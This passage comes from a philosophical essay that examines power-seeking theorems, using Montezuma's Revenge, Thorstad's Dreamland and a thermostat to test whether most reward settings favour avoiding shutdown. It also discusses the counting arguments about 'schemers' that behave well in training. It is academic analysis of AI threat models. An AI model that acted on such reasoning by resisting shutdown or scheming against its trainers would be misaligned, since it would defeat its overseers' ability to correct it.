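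A player might also leave the room, come back and wait. Its last screen could look the same as if the player had only opened the door, so it would count as a stay screen. This mistake can't inflate the result, because the chance of having left is always at least as high as the chance of ending on a leave screen.

The proof covers a perfect planner, which could find the best screen by searching every sequence of 1,000 actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 10^699 sequences, so that search is infeasible. The reward functions are also unrealistic, since one that gives each screen an unrelated number would look like noise to a person.

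Leaving the room is also a weaker sign of power-seeking than avoiding death in Pac-Man. Only the final screen matters here, so no move can add to the final screens the player can still reach. The player has the most power, in Turner's sense, at the start. Heading for the door preserves some of the power that the player would lose by waiting, because most other rooms are out of reach once only a few steps remain.

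### Swapping the key and the sword

People who design rewards usually base them on a few features. In the paper's more realistic version, each kind of item has a fixed value, and the reward is the total value of the items the player holds at the end. The parameter is a list of four values, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the permutations swap these values between kinds of item.

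Turner and Tadepalli imagine a training method that can explore the first room and the three rooms to its right. A player that stays in the first room ends up with nothing or the key, while one that leaves can end up with a sword, or a sword and a key. They reason that if training produces a player that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the player would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two values would therefore make training produce a player that leaves.

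The paper's list of endings creates a problem for this argument, because a player that can get both items has no reason to choose between them. The first two rows below use positive values, as the paper assumes, and the last two give one item a negative value.

| Key's value | Sword's value | Nothing | Key only | Sword only | Both | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | both, so leave |
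| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | both, so leave |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | key only, so stay |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 | sword only, so leave |

If both items have positive values, a player that can get both will leave whether or not the values are swapped. The training method still satisfies the definition, but only in the way that a chooser that always picks B does, because no setting favours staying. Swapping the values changes what the player does if one item carries a penalty, or if the player can learn to fetch either item but not both.

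The paper's appendix derives a threefold tendency for a perfect player in the whole level to leave the first room, by swapping the key's value with the sword's, the torch's and the amulet's. It also explains why the analysis of learners has to exclude the reward function that makes every item worthless. A learner that gets no reward tends to stay in the first room. Swapping four zeros changes nothing, so this reward function is an orbit by itself. If it favours staying, no permutation can turn it into one that favours leaving, and the definition is not met.

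### Which learners can leave the room?

Turner and Tadepalli used a published result, in which the 2015 algorithm DQN scored zero, to infer that DQN fails the test. They did not train any players themselves. A learner that scores zero has never picked up the key, so it received no reward in training. It would have learned the same behaviour whether the key was worth 5 points or 500.

Go-Explore, published in 2021, saves promising positions and returns to them to explore further. It was therefore reasonable to expect high retargetability, but Turner and Tadepalli didn't test this by swapping item values and retraining.

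Both algorithms are now outdated. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a mean score of 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 43,791 for Go-Explore and 9,429 for MEME, a strong method that rewards a learner for novelty. The new method first searches by running many copies of the game with mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the position of the copy with the most points or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. A second phase then trains a policy on the best runs, starting near the end of each and working backwards.

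This method can clearly leave the first room, and it would probably pass the key-and-sword test under some choice of values. But Mhammedi and Cohan used the game's own rewards, so their scores measure exploration, not retargetability. They also chose to count a lost life as failure during the search, which favours survival whatever the items are worth. This makes it harder to explain survival by counting reward functions. The method also relies on resetting the game to saved positions, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with physical machines.

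Language models have progressed quickly at similar games. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Montezuma's Revenge, where it identified the key as its goal but scored zero because it couldn't carry out the moves. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had won NetHack, a long dungeon game, on its third attempt. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how the model wrote its own software to play the game.

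A month later, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four general-purpose coding agents had killed the game's final dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs over 27 hours and died 605 times. Once, all four jumped into the void on purpose to empty the area and reset a dragon that had got stuck. A player who dies in Minecraft reappears at its bed and can still reach the rest of the game. An argument that most goals favour survival has little force in such a world, however capable the players are.

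### Are better training methods more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture from the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They argue that a useful training method should work for many tasks, and that being able to train a system for many tasks means being able to redirect the results. In their example, if the reward is 1 for staying at the start of the game and 0 for everything else, any reasonable method will train a player to stay put. If the reward is instead 1 for reaching the end of the game, only a method that explores very well will train a player to finish it.

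The support for this conjecture is uneven. The paper gives proofs for the perfect player and an approximate argument for the bandit learner. It discusses the three extra rooms informally, infers its conclusion about DQN from another experiment, and states only an expectation about Go-Explore. It presents the general link between capability and retargetability as speculation.

The key and the sword show why the conjecture is plausible and why it needs qualification. If the values are positive, designers can't redirect a method that never finds the key. A better method, which can learn to fetch either item but not both, produces a player that stays or leaves depending on the values. A still better method produces a player that fetches both and always leaves. The formal definition ranks this last method highest because it is retargetable by any number of permutations, but swapping the values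 no longer changes whether the player leaves.

A method can also improve by specialising. Engineers might make a chess program much stronger without making it easier to train for another task. The conjecture is more convincing for general-purpose methods, which people value because they can be adapted to new tasks.

Turner and Tadepalli make a related mathematical conjecture about procedures that improve with time. If such a procedure's choice probabilities approach those of a procedure with a most-settings tendency, they expect it to have the same tendency after some finite time, under "rather mild conditions". Some condition is necessary, because a procedure could favour A over B by 1/t at every setting after t steps. In the limit, A and B would tie at every setting, which satisfies the definition of a tendency towards B, but at every finite time the procedure would favour A at every setting.

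### Whose parameter is the reward function?

In the item version of the game, the trainer sets the reward function by choosing four numbers. A program uses them to adjust the network, and the resulting policy presses buttons in response to what is on the screen. One can test whether swapping the numbers changes where the player ends up without assuming that the player wants anything. The same test applies whether training produces a rigid policy or one that plans.

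*Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, distinguishes between a goal as a target state towards which an agent steers and a goal as a success metric by which a trainer judges the agent. The reward function is a goal only in the second sense. The essay adds that learning and acting are separate in a system whose training has a cut-off, but happen together in people, who keep learning. If a machine kept learning from rewards after release, someone could redirect the behaviour of the acting system itself, so the training process and the policy would be much less distinct.

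In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) for the point that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Suppose the key always lies to the left of the start and the sword to the right. Rewarding the key might train a player that seeks keys, or one that just goes left. Both earn the same reward, but moving the key to the other side of the room would reveal the difference. Rewarding the sword instead might produce a player that just goes right. The training process would then be retargetable, even though neither the left-going player nor the right-going one has keys or swords as its goal.

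Turner's essay removes one kind of anthropomorphism, the assumption that a machine craves its reward as an addict craves a drug. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's point fits best where reward only adjusts a network during training. When a system uses a reward function to compare plans while it acts, as the perfect player in the 1,000-step example does, the function is part of the acting system, and it is much more plausible to call it the system's own goal.

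### The step to internal goals

Turner and Tadepalli forecast that once training methods become good enough, trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world. They base this partly on a hypothesis, which they call speculation, that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, they say, most settings of the reward function would produce policies that tend to seek power.

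The argument about DQN shows why the forecast needs something like an internal goal. A reward that a learner never receives can't affect what it learns. If a system is never allowed to resist shutdown during training, it never receives the rewards for what it could have achieved by resisting. Changing those rewards would therefore not affect its training, just as a more valuable key would not have affected DQN's. The choice of reward function can affect what the system later does about shutdown only if training on other situations leaves something in the policy that carries over to shutdown. An internal goal would carry over, because the agent could work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal.

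An internal goal of this kind is a desire in the modest sense of a stored representation that the system consults. The forecast, unlike the theorem, depends on the system having such a desire, so a critic who says that the argument for dangerous power-seeking relies on desires is right about this part of it. But the forecast isn't a naive projection of human psychology onto machines, because whether training produces such representations is an empirical question.

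A player can also carry habits beyond training without representing any goal. Training might produce a player that opens every door it finds, whichever items are valuable. Such a player would also leave unfamiliar rooms, but because of what it learned about doors, not because most arrangements of item values favour leaving. The counting argument applies to behaviour outside training only if swapping rewards also swaps the resulting goals, without strongly favouring some of them. If most reward functions instil the same goal, we learn little about the range of goals from what holds for a majority of reward functions.

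Turner later said that the power-seeking theorems are informative about objects such as internal utility functions, defined over the concepts an agent uses in planning, and not about optimal policies for a reward function. This reading starts from whatever goals the agent has, so it avoids the problem that reward may not become the goal. It also makes the parameter very like a desire, and it leaves open which internal goals training is likely to produce. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later tried to address that question with a model of goals that fit the rewards seen in training.

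If we read the parameter as the trainer's reward function, the account needs no desires and we can test it by retraining, but it covers only behaviour that training can shape. Reading the parameter as an internal utility function means the account can extend to new situations, but only for systems that have such a function and use it to choose.

### Imitation and instructions

Turner has also pointed out that imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrations, can't be retargeted by changing a utility function. If someone trains a player on recordings of people who fetch the key and stop, raising the sword's value has no effect, because the training doesn't use values. Turner sees this as a possible safety advantage, since an imitator is biased towards behaviour its demonstrators showed.

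One can still retarget an imitator by changing the recordings. For example, recordings of people who fetch the sword would send the player out of the room. The parameter is then the set of demonstrations. The definition's condition on permissible settings matters here because people can't record a strategy that nobody knows how to carry out, and they can leave out recordings of people seizing control. The protection depends on how well they select the recordings, because people sometimes seek power and a faithful imitator could copy that.

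An instruction to a language model can also count as a parameter. If "key" and "sword" are swapped in "fetch the sword and leave the key", a model that understands both instructions will go to a different place. This requires no retraining, so the finished system itself is retargetable, unlike the policy in Montezuma's Revenge. Faldor and colleagues directed their Minecraft agents this way, using the same coding agent as for software work and giving it a description of the environment and one paragraph that set the objective of defeating the dragon. Their run is good evidence that words can direct a capable system through a long task, but they tried only one objective, so it doesn't show what most objectives would lead to. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) varies the instruction by adding a short ending to each prompt that either encourages a model to preserve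 its ability to act or forbids conduct such as deception and resisting shutdown, and it measures how far the model's answers differ. Those endings change what the model may do while pursuing its task, whereas the theorem's permutations would change the task itself. To test whether most tasks lead a model to avoid shutdown, researchers would have to swap the tasks, leave the means unmentioned and count how often the model still tried to avoid it.

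## A harmless region with many states, and an agent that prefers shutdown

Counting how many tasks lead a model to avoid shutdown requires a list of tasks, just as counting utility functions requires a list of outcomes. Theorem 3.6 works with whatever list the analyst supplies. Thorstad uses this freedom to argue against the 2021 theorem, redrawing its shutdown example so that the same counting method favours a harmless result.

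### Dreamland

In the original example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can stay in its current state or move to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

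Suppose Dreamland has ten states, and the reward function again gives 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. The rewarded state can now be any of 17. In ten cases it is in Dreamland, so the best policy is to go there. In four cases it is a room state that the agent can keep visiting, and in the remaining three all policies tie. Going to Dreamland therefore beats staying in the rooms by ten cases to four, whereas avoiding shutdown was better by four to one when there was a single shutdown state. Adding states to Dreamland would widen the margin.

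Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two replies, both of which weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. But then engineers could remove the threat by teaching their systems about Dreamland, and an argument for existential risk needs a threat that is harder to fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a thousand sheep-counting states would hardly change the agent's behaviour, we can't infer much about that behaviour from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

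The first reply is less of a problem than he suggests. If the door to Dreamland were always open, most reward functions would make the agent go there at once instead of working, so engineers would have to open it only when they wanted to stop the system. The second reply matters more, and the 2022 definitions let us work out its effect. Suppose the only room has two places where the agent can settle, Dreamland has ten, and only the place where the agent settles matters. A maximiser with unequal utilities then behaves as follows.

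| How the analyst lists the outcomes | Share of arrangements that favour Dreamland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in Dreamland, two in the room | 10/12 | 5 to 1 for Dreamland |
| One for all of Dreamland, two in the room | 1/3 | 2 to 1 for the room |
| One for all of Dreamland, one for the room | 1/2 | even |

The building and the agent's abilities are the same in every row. An analyst could also keep all twelve outcomes but permit only utility functions that give every Dreamland state the same number. Swapping the room with a Dreamland state would then change that state's number and leave the other nine unchanged, so the resulting function would not be permissible. No permissible rearrangement turns a setting that favours Dreamland into one that favours the room, or the reverse, so the procedure is not retargetable in either direction and the theorem gives no prediction.

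To choose between these lists, we have to know which differences matter to the agent. An agent may care which sheep it counts even if the resulting states look alike to an engineer, and it may be indifferent between two rooms that look nothing alike. If the agent has desires, dividing outcomes by what matters to it therefore brings part of those desires back into an argument that seemed to do without them. It brings back only part because knowing that an agent distinguishes cherries from apples doesn't tell us which it prefers. If the system has no desires, we only need to know whether its behaviour responds to the difference, which we can test by changing one reward at a time.

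*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum essay, compares such choices with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The word "random" doesn't specify how to pick the chord, and the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

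Using orbits avoids part of this problem because, once the list of outcomes is fixed, the theorem compares finite numbers of rearrangements and needs no distribution over utilities. But there is no comparable way to choose the list, and in the table above the list alone determines which side more rearrangements favor.

### An agent that values shutdown most

Thorstad's second case keeps the original eight states, and the agent shuts itself down. It values shutdown at 3, the two inner states of the left room at 2 each, those of the right room at 1 each, and the start and the two entry states at 0.

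These eight numbers have 1,680 different arrangements. If we rank policies by long-run average reward, as before, avoiding shutdown ranks higher in 1,210 of them, shutdown ranks higher in 321, and the two tie in 149. The agent still shuts itself down, because it acts on the one arrangement it has. Thorstad calls such counts motivationally inert, meaning that they don't move the agent to act.

Thorstad then considers whether the count might instead show that the agent is lucky to prefer shutdown, since it could easily have had one of the other arrangements. If so, people who train many similar agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He replies that he himself values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the numbers swapped he would be a robber, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents,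 genes and upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but it hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

The example shows that the number of rearrangements is a poor measure of how easily things could have gone differently, but AI values may still be less stable than Thorstad's. We know much more about how people come to dislike robbery than about how training would produce a dislike of seizing control.

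Tarsney sets out two premises that could support a defence: that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, and that designers will find it hard to be confident, before they release a system, that training has given it the goals they intended. He does not argue for either premise, and he thinks it unclear whether aligning AI systems will be hard. But if designers know only that training has produced a capable system, they might use the count as a first estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. Someone who already knows that an agent values shutdown at 3 has no use for the other 1,679 arrangements.

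Thorstad thinks that such evidence already exists and is reassuring. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that a system can recognise a badly specified goal, which counts against treating all arrangements of values as equally likely. The answer is weaker evidence of how a system would act, since an agent may behave differently during a long task than it says it would.

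### What carries over to the 2022 theorem

Thorstad directs these arguments at the 2021 model, though he expects many of them to apply to the theorems that extend it. The Dreamland example does apply to the 2022 theorem, and to more kinds of system than it did in the 2021 model. A minimiser has the same tendency across most settings as a maximiser, so it too would usually settle in Dreamland if the analyst listed each sheep-counting state separately. The point about inert counts also applies, because a numbered chooser set to 1 sends Pac-Man to the ghost every time, whatever it would have done at the other five settings.

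His complaint that the model leaves out learning and training applies only partly to the 2022 theorem, where the decision procedure can be a whole training process with the designers' reward function as its parameter. "It could easily have been otherwise" then means that the designers could easily have chosen the swapped rewards. But the theorem doesn't cover which rewards designers choose, a problem that Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, called designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices people will actually make. A proof that a good reward function has many bad permutations shows at most that designers should use some judgment. The claim that choosing well will be difficult needs a separate argument.

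Two other objections in the 2024 paper have less force against the general theorem of 2022. One is that the models are meant to describe AI systems clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent them with simple reinforcement learning, which most psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. The theorem makes no assumption about how a procedure works internally, so this objection applies only to particular uses of it.

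The other objection is that the models cover only agents with little moral understanding or motivation. If a system refused to disempower people whatever its parameter was, it would not be retargetable towards disempowering them, so the theorem would not apply to it. The disagreement is then about whether advanced systems will be retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't cover procedures that aren't retargetable. They also say the results are no cause for concern if a system's aims match human interests, since people would then want a robotic cartographer, for example, to avoid deactivation.

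The objection that carries over most fully concerns the conclusion. Thorstad argues that to support fears of catastrophe, one must show that many agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show this. It answers the separate objection that people could switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. The 2022 theorem doesn't narrow the gap, because it lets the analyst choose the two sets of outcomes and doesn't address how those outcomes would affect anyone.

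### The parallel with overfitting

A wider dispute about counting began with a different argument, from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. He had suggested that training might produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Many different goals would motivate a system to scheme, while behaving well for the intended reasons requires fairly specific goals, so there are in a sense more schemers that training could produce.

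Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most of the other problems wrong. By this reasoning, the network should have overfit, meaning that it would fit its training examples and fail on new ones, but it learned to solve new problems too.

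Networks can fail in the way the count predicts. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on training data and no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these bad networks often differed little from those of good ones. Ordinary training still found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Training favours some functions very strongly over others, and a count that weights them all equally leaves this out.

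Turner, who had seen a draft of this essay, went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named his two theorem papers as examples. He also said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximise reward.

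Turner's verdict concerns the step from most settings to likely behaviour. The proofs are about settings and remain valid. He was arguing against the idea that ordinary training on text and light tuning with human feedback would turn a language model into a schemer, and he explicitly excluded systems that people train to be agentic and autonomous. When a reader asked about long training on real-world outcomes in a rich environment, he answered that it could be a very bad idea, since training for agency may well produce agency. That exception matters more now that developers train models to carry out long tasks by themselves.

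Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted combinations of parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A network's behaviour depends on these numbers, and more combinations of them produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting combinations therefore gives more weight to networks that have really learned addition. Evan Hubinger, who has argued that training could produce deceptive systems, agreed that counting functions is invalid and said he had always meant to count parameter combinations.

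This answers the overfitting parallel, but it makes the argument much harder to carry out. Turner says a repaired version would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, and nobody understands networks well enough to do that. Another participant asked what counting possibilities still adds once some carry far more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

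*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how people actually train systems. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space one chose to count. The author replied that, among all possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs, yet natural selection produced plenty of legged animals. We can therefore infer little from the size of the fraction until we know what process is doing the selecting.

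### How little follows from ignorance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests whether a model that openly gives machines desires supports stronger conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that she has desires, that she acts on them rationally, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. This means that we expect no possible world to satisfy her better than any other, that she is as likely to like a world as to dislike it to the same degree, and that knowing how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest.

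Even if we grant all this, when Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of picking each one.

This result helps to explain Dreamland. Extra states attract a majority of agents only when the agents can later choose among them. Suppose instead that Sia would land in a random Dreamland state and have to stay there, and her only alternative was a single fixed place in the room. She would be as likely to choose Dreamland as that place, whether Dreamland had ten states or ten million.

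Gallow finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The first of these biases is modest. Suppose one of three acts has a certain result, while each of the other two could lead with equal probability to any of four worlds. If the strengths of her desires follow a normal distribution, Sia picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

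The third bias fits the original Pac-Man maze, where turning right leads to a further choice between fruits. But none of the three is a bias towards survival or resources in themselves. An agent that stays switched on with only one thing left to do has gained no choices. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she might even leave more to chance, because she could not foresee what she would choose afterwards. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

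He also distinguishes decisions by how finely they divide outcomes. In what he calls a small-world decision, different acts can lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, the description of each outcome includes the act the agent chose, so the agent can care about the act too. He classes the 2021 theorem with the small-world models, but thinks real decisions are grand-world ones. For instance, an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more resources, and a list of final results would omit that interruption. Dividing outcomes more finely removes grounds for expecting a majority here, whereas in Dreamland it created one.

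Tarsney is more favourable to the idea of convergence. He proves that if one option makes available everything another does and something more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any gamble it had before, it is almost certain to choose the more powerful option, and it may give something up or take a risk to get it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and much less follows in those cases.

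No measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which of them agents with random goals will tend to choose. The example behind Tarsney's proof shows why. Suppose one option lets Pac-Man rule out one of the ghost, the cherry and the apple, leaving an even chance of the other two. A second option lets it give one outcome a 3/5 chance and the others 1/5 each. An agent that gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0 expects 1 from the first option and 0.8 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two 0 expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so it prefers the second. Swapping utilities between outcomes cannot turn one kind of agent into the other, so their utility functions belong to different orbits. Every agent in one orbit prefers the first option and every agent in the other prefers the second,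 so there is no most-settings tendency towards either.

Tarsney's results are most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. The results predict much less in a world with many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and rules out other things an agent may want. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and without that claim his results don't establish how likely such an agent is to seek power.

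### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Training shapes which goals an agent acquires. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to account for this by counting only reward functions under which everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal. They call these the training-compatible goals.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

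Krakovna and Kramár then imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where one action leads to shutdown and the others don't. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward once. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ, when the agent heads for that state and keeps returning. For example, if the agent reaches the state on its tenth step and then stays there, V is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.7 when γ is 0.8. The proof uses recurrent states for which V exceeds 1.

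If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be larger than that of any such recurrent state, because the agent could have collected the recurrent state's reward V times instead. Swapping the two rewards puts the larger one on the state that the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Each recurrent state provides a different swap, and with n of them Theorem 3.6 gives a tendency of strength n to avoid shutdown. With nine recurrent states, at least nine tenths of the goals in each orbit do not favour shutting down.

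The swaps are permissible because they change rewards only in states the agent never visited in training, so the new goal seems to fit the training as well as the old one. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any training situation. The argument also works only if the agent couldn't have reached the states with changed rewards during training. Otherwise, a large enough reward in those states could make one of the agent's training actions a mistake, and the new goal would no longer fit.

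This improves on counting all reward functions because it removes goals that the training evidence rules out. But Krakovna and Kramár also assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that remain. The addition example casts doubt on that assumption, because all the bad functions in it fit the training problems too. CoinRun also casts doubt on it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek the coin, although countless stranger goals would still have fitted. Dreamland is a problem for this theorem as well. If a large harmless network with many recurrent states replaced the shutdown state, the same kind of swap would favour entering that network.

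The repair also relies on goals, because Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns "internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes". Turner and Tadepalli's forecast about trained agents depends on the same modest kind of desire. Krakovna and Kramár list this assumption first among those they would like later work to examine or relax.

This assumption is hard to relax, because the learned goal is what connects training with the new situation. Without it, one could count the possible behaviours that fit the training, but that method fails for addition. Belrose and Pope discuss a way to defend counting goals while rejecting counting behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that if we treat any possibilities as equally likely, they should only be the ones that explain the rest. If goals explain behaviour, we may count goals and ignore the number of behaviours. This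 defence requires goals to be real causes inside the system, separate from the abilities that serve them.

Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will be built this way. A network that could pursue any goal placed in a "goal slot" would have to keep knowledge irrelevant to its present task, which is inefficient. They also doubt that a score inside a system must be the system's goal. In their example, hospital software uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that, with more plans to choose from, the software would find ones that exploit the rating program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

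Researchers could repair the argument in two ways without appealing to goals. They could estimate how many of the parameter combinations that fit the training would lead a network to avoid shutdown in a new situation, as Turner's 2024 essay suggests, or they could swap rewards, retrain the network and observe what happens. Both methods depend on facts about how networks learn, which researchers can't get from the permutations, and the second covers only the situations they have tested.

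## The thermostat dial: is a retargetable parameter a desire under another name?

Retraining a network on different rewards can show that a parameter redirects the network, but not whether that parameter is a desire. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about a much simpler machine, the thermostat.

The definitions in Turner and Tadepalli's paper apply to a thermostat, although the paper doesn't discuss one. Suppose that on a freezing day a heater can warm a room to 15, 20 or 25 degrees Celsius and keep it there, depending on how someone sets the dial. The parameter is the number on the dial, and the outcome is the temperature at which the room settles. Let A be the set containing 15 degrees, and B the set containing 20 and 25. Only the 15-degree setting favours A. Swapping 15 with 20 turns it into a setting that favours B, and swapping 15 with 25 turns it into the other setting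 that favours B. The thermostat is therefore retargetable from A to B by two permutations, and two of its three settings lead to B.

This tendency isn't power-seeking, because the heater can bring a room at 25 degrees to the same three temperatures as a room at 15. By the 2021 formula, all three temperatures have the same power as γ approaches 1, because the time needed to warm or cool the room stops mattering. The tendency isn't a preference for warmth either, since its direction depends on which temperatures are in A and B. If A contains 25 and B contains 15 and 20, the same thermostat tends towards cooler rooms. If A contains 20 and B contains the other two, it tends away from the middle temperature.

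The setting is a better candidate for a desire than the tendency. With the dial at 20, the thermostat warms a cold room to 20 degrees and does so again after someone lets in cold air. Unlike the numbered chooser, it is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, although the theorem applies to both in the same way.

### McCarthy's two descriptions

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even thermostats could have beliefs. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. In the philosopher John Searle's account, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy answered that it had three: that it was too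 hot, too cold or just right.

McCarthy's paper ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat (that the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On this description, turning the dial changes what the thermostat believes but doesn't change its goal. In a room at 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 15 believes that the room is too hot, and one set to 20 believes that it is too cold, but both want the room to be OK.

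McCarthy also offers a slightly more complex description, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He treats goals as beliefs about what would be good, so on this description the setting is the goal, and turning the dial changes it. He wrote that it wasn't clear which description was better, though he preferred the second for anyone who wanted to allow for a faulty thermometer. We can't use retargetability to choose between them, because the room ends up at the same temperature on either description.

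Describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs and goals can help with repairs. Suppose a room is stuck at 25 degrees. The dial may be at 25, the sensor may read too low, or the heating may fail to switch off. In McCarthy's terms, these are an unwelcome goal, a false belief and an action the thermostat can't carry out, and only the first calls for turning the dial. When his own house overheated, McCarthy considered two false beliefs the thermostat might have before the plumber found a stuck valve.

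McCarthy found it hard to ascribe goals to a car, even though a car is far more complex than a thermostat. He preferred the ascription that explained a machine's behaviour with the fewest beliefs. By that standard the numbered chooser has no goal, because it observes nothing and its table already gives every choice it will make.

### Desire as a means of prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if what he calls the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. The strategy is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly.

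By this standard, everything might count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing that belief and desire to the lectern correctly predicts that it won't move, but everybody knew that already, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

The dial is a better case than the lectern because someone who reads 20 on it can predict, without having watched the heater, that it will come on in a cold room and go off once the room is warm. When somebody turns the dial to 25, the prediction changes correctly. An engineer could make the same predictions from the wiring, but Dennett replies that the strategy's success is an objective fact even if other methods also work. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss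 something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order for shares.

Dennett nevertheless calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. Its control mechanism would regulate volume or speed if attached to a water tank or a train, so very little about its inner state concerns temperature. He then imagines giving it an eye to spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to use for anything else and its states more definitely about the heat in a particular room. He finds no "magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a person.

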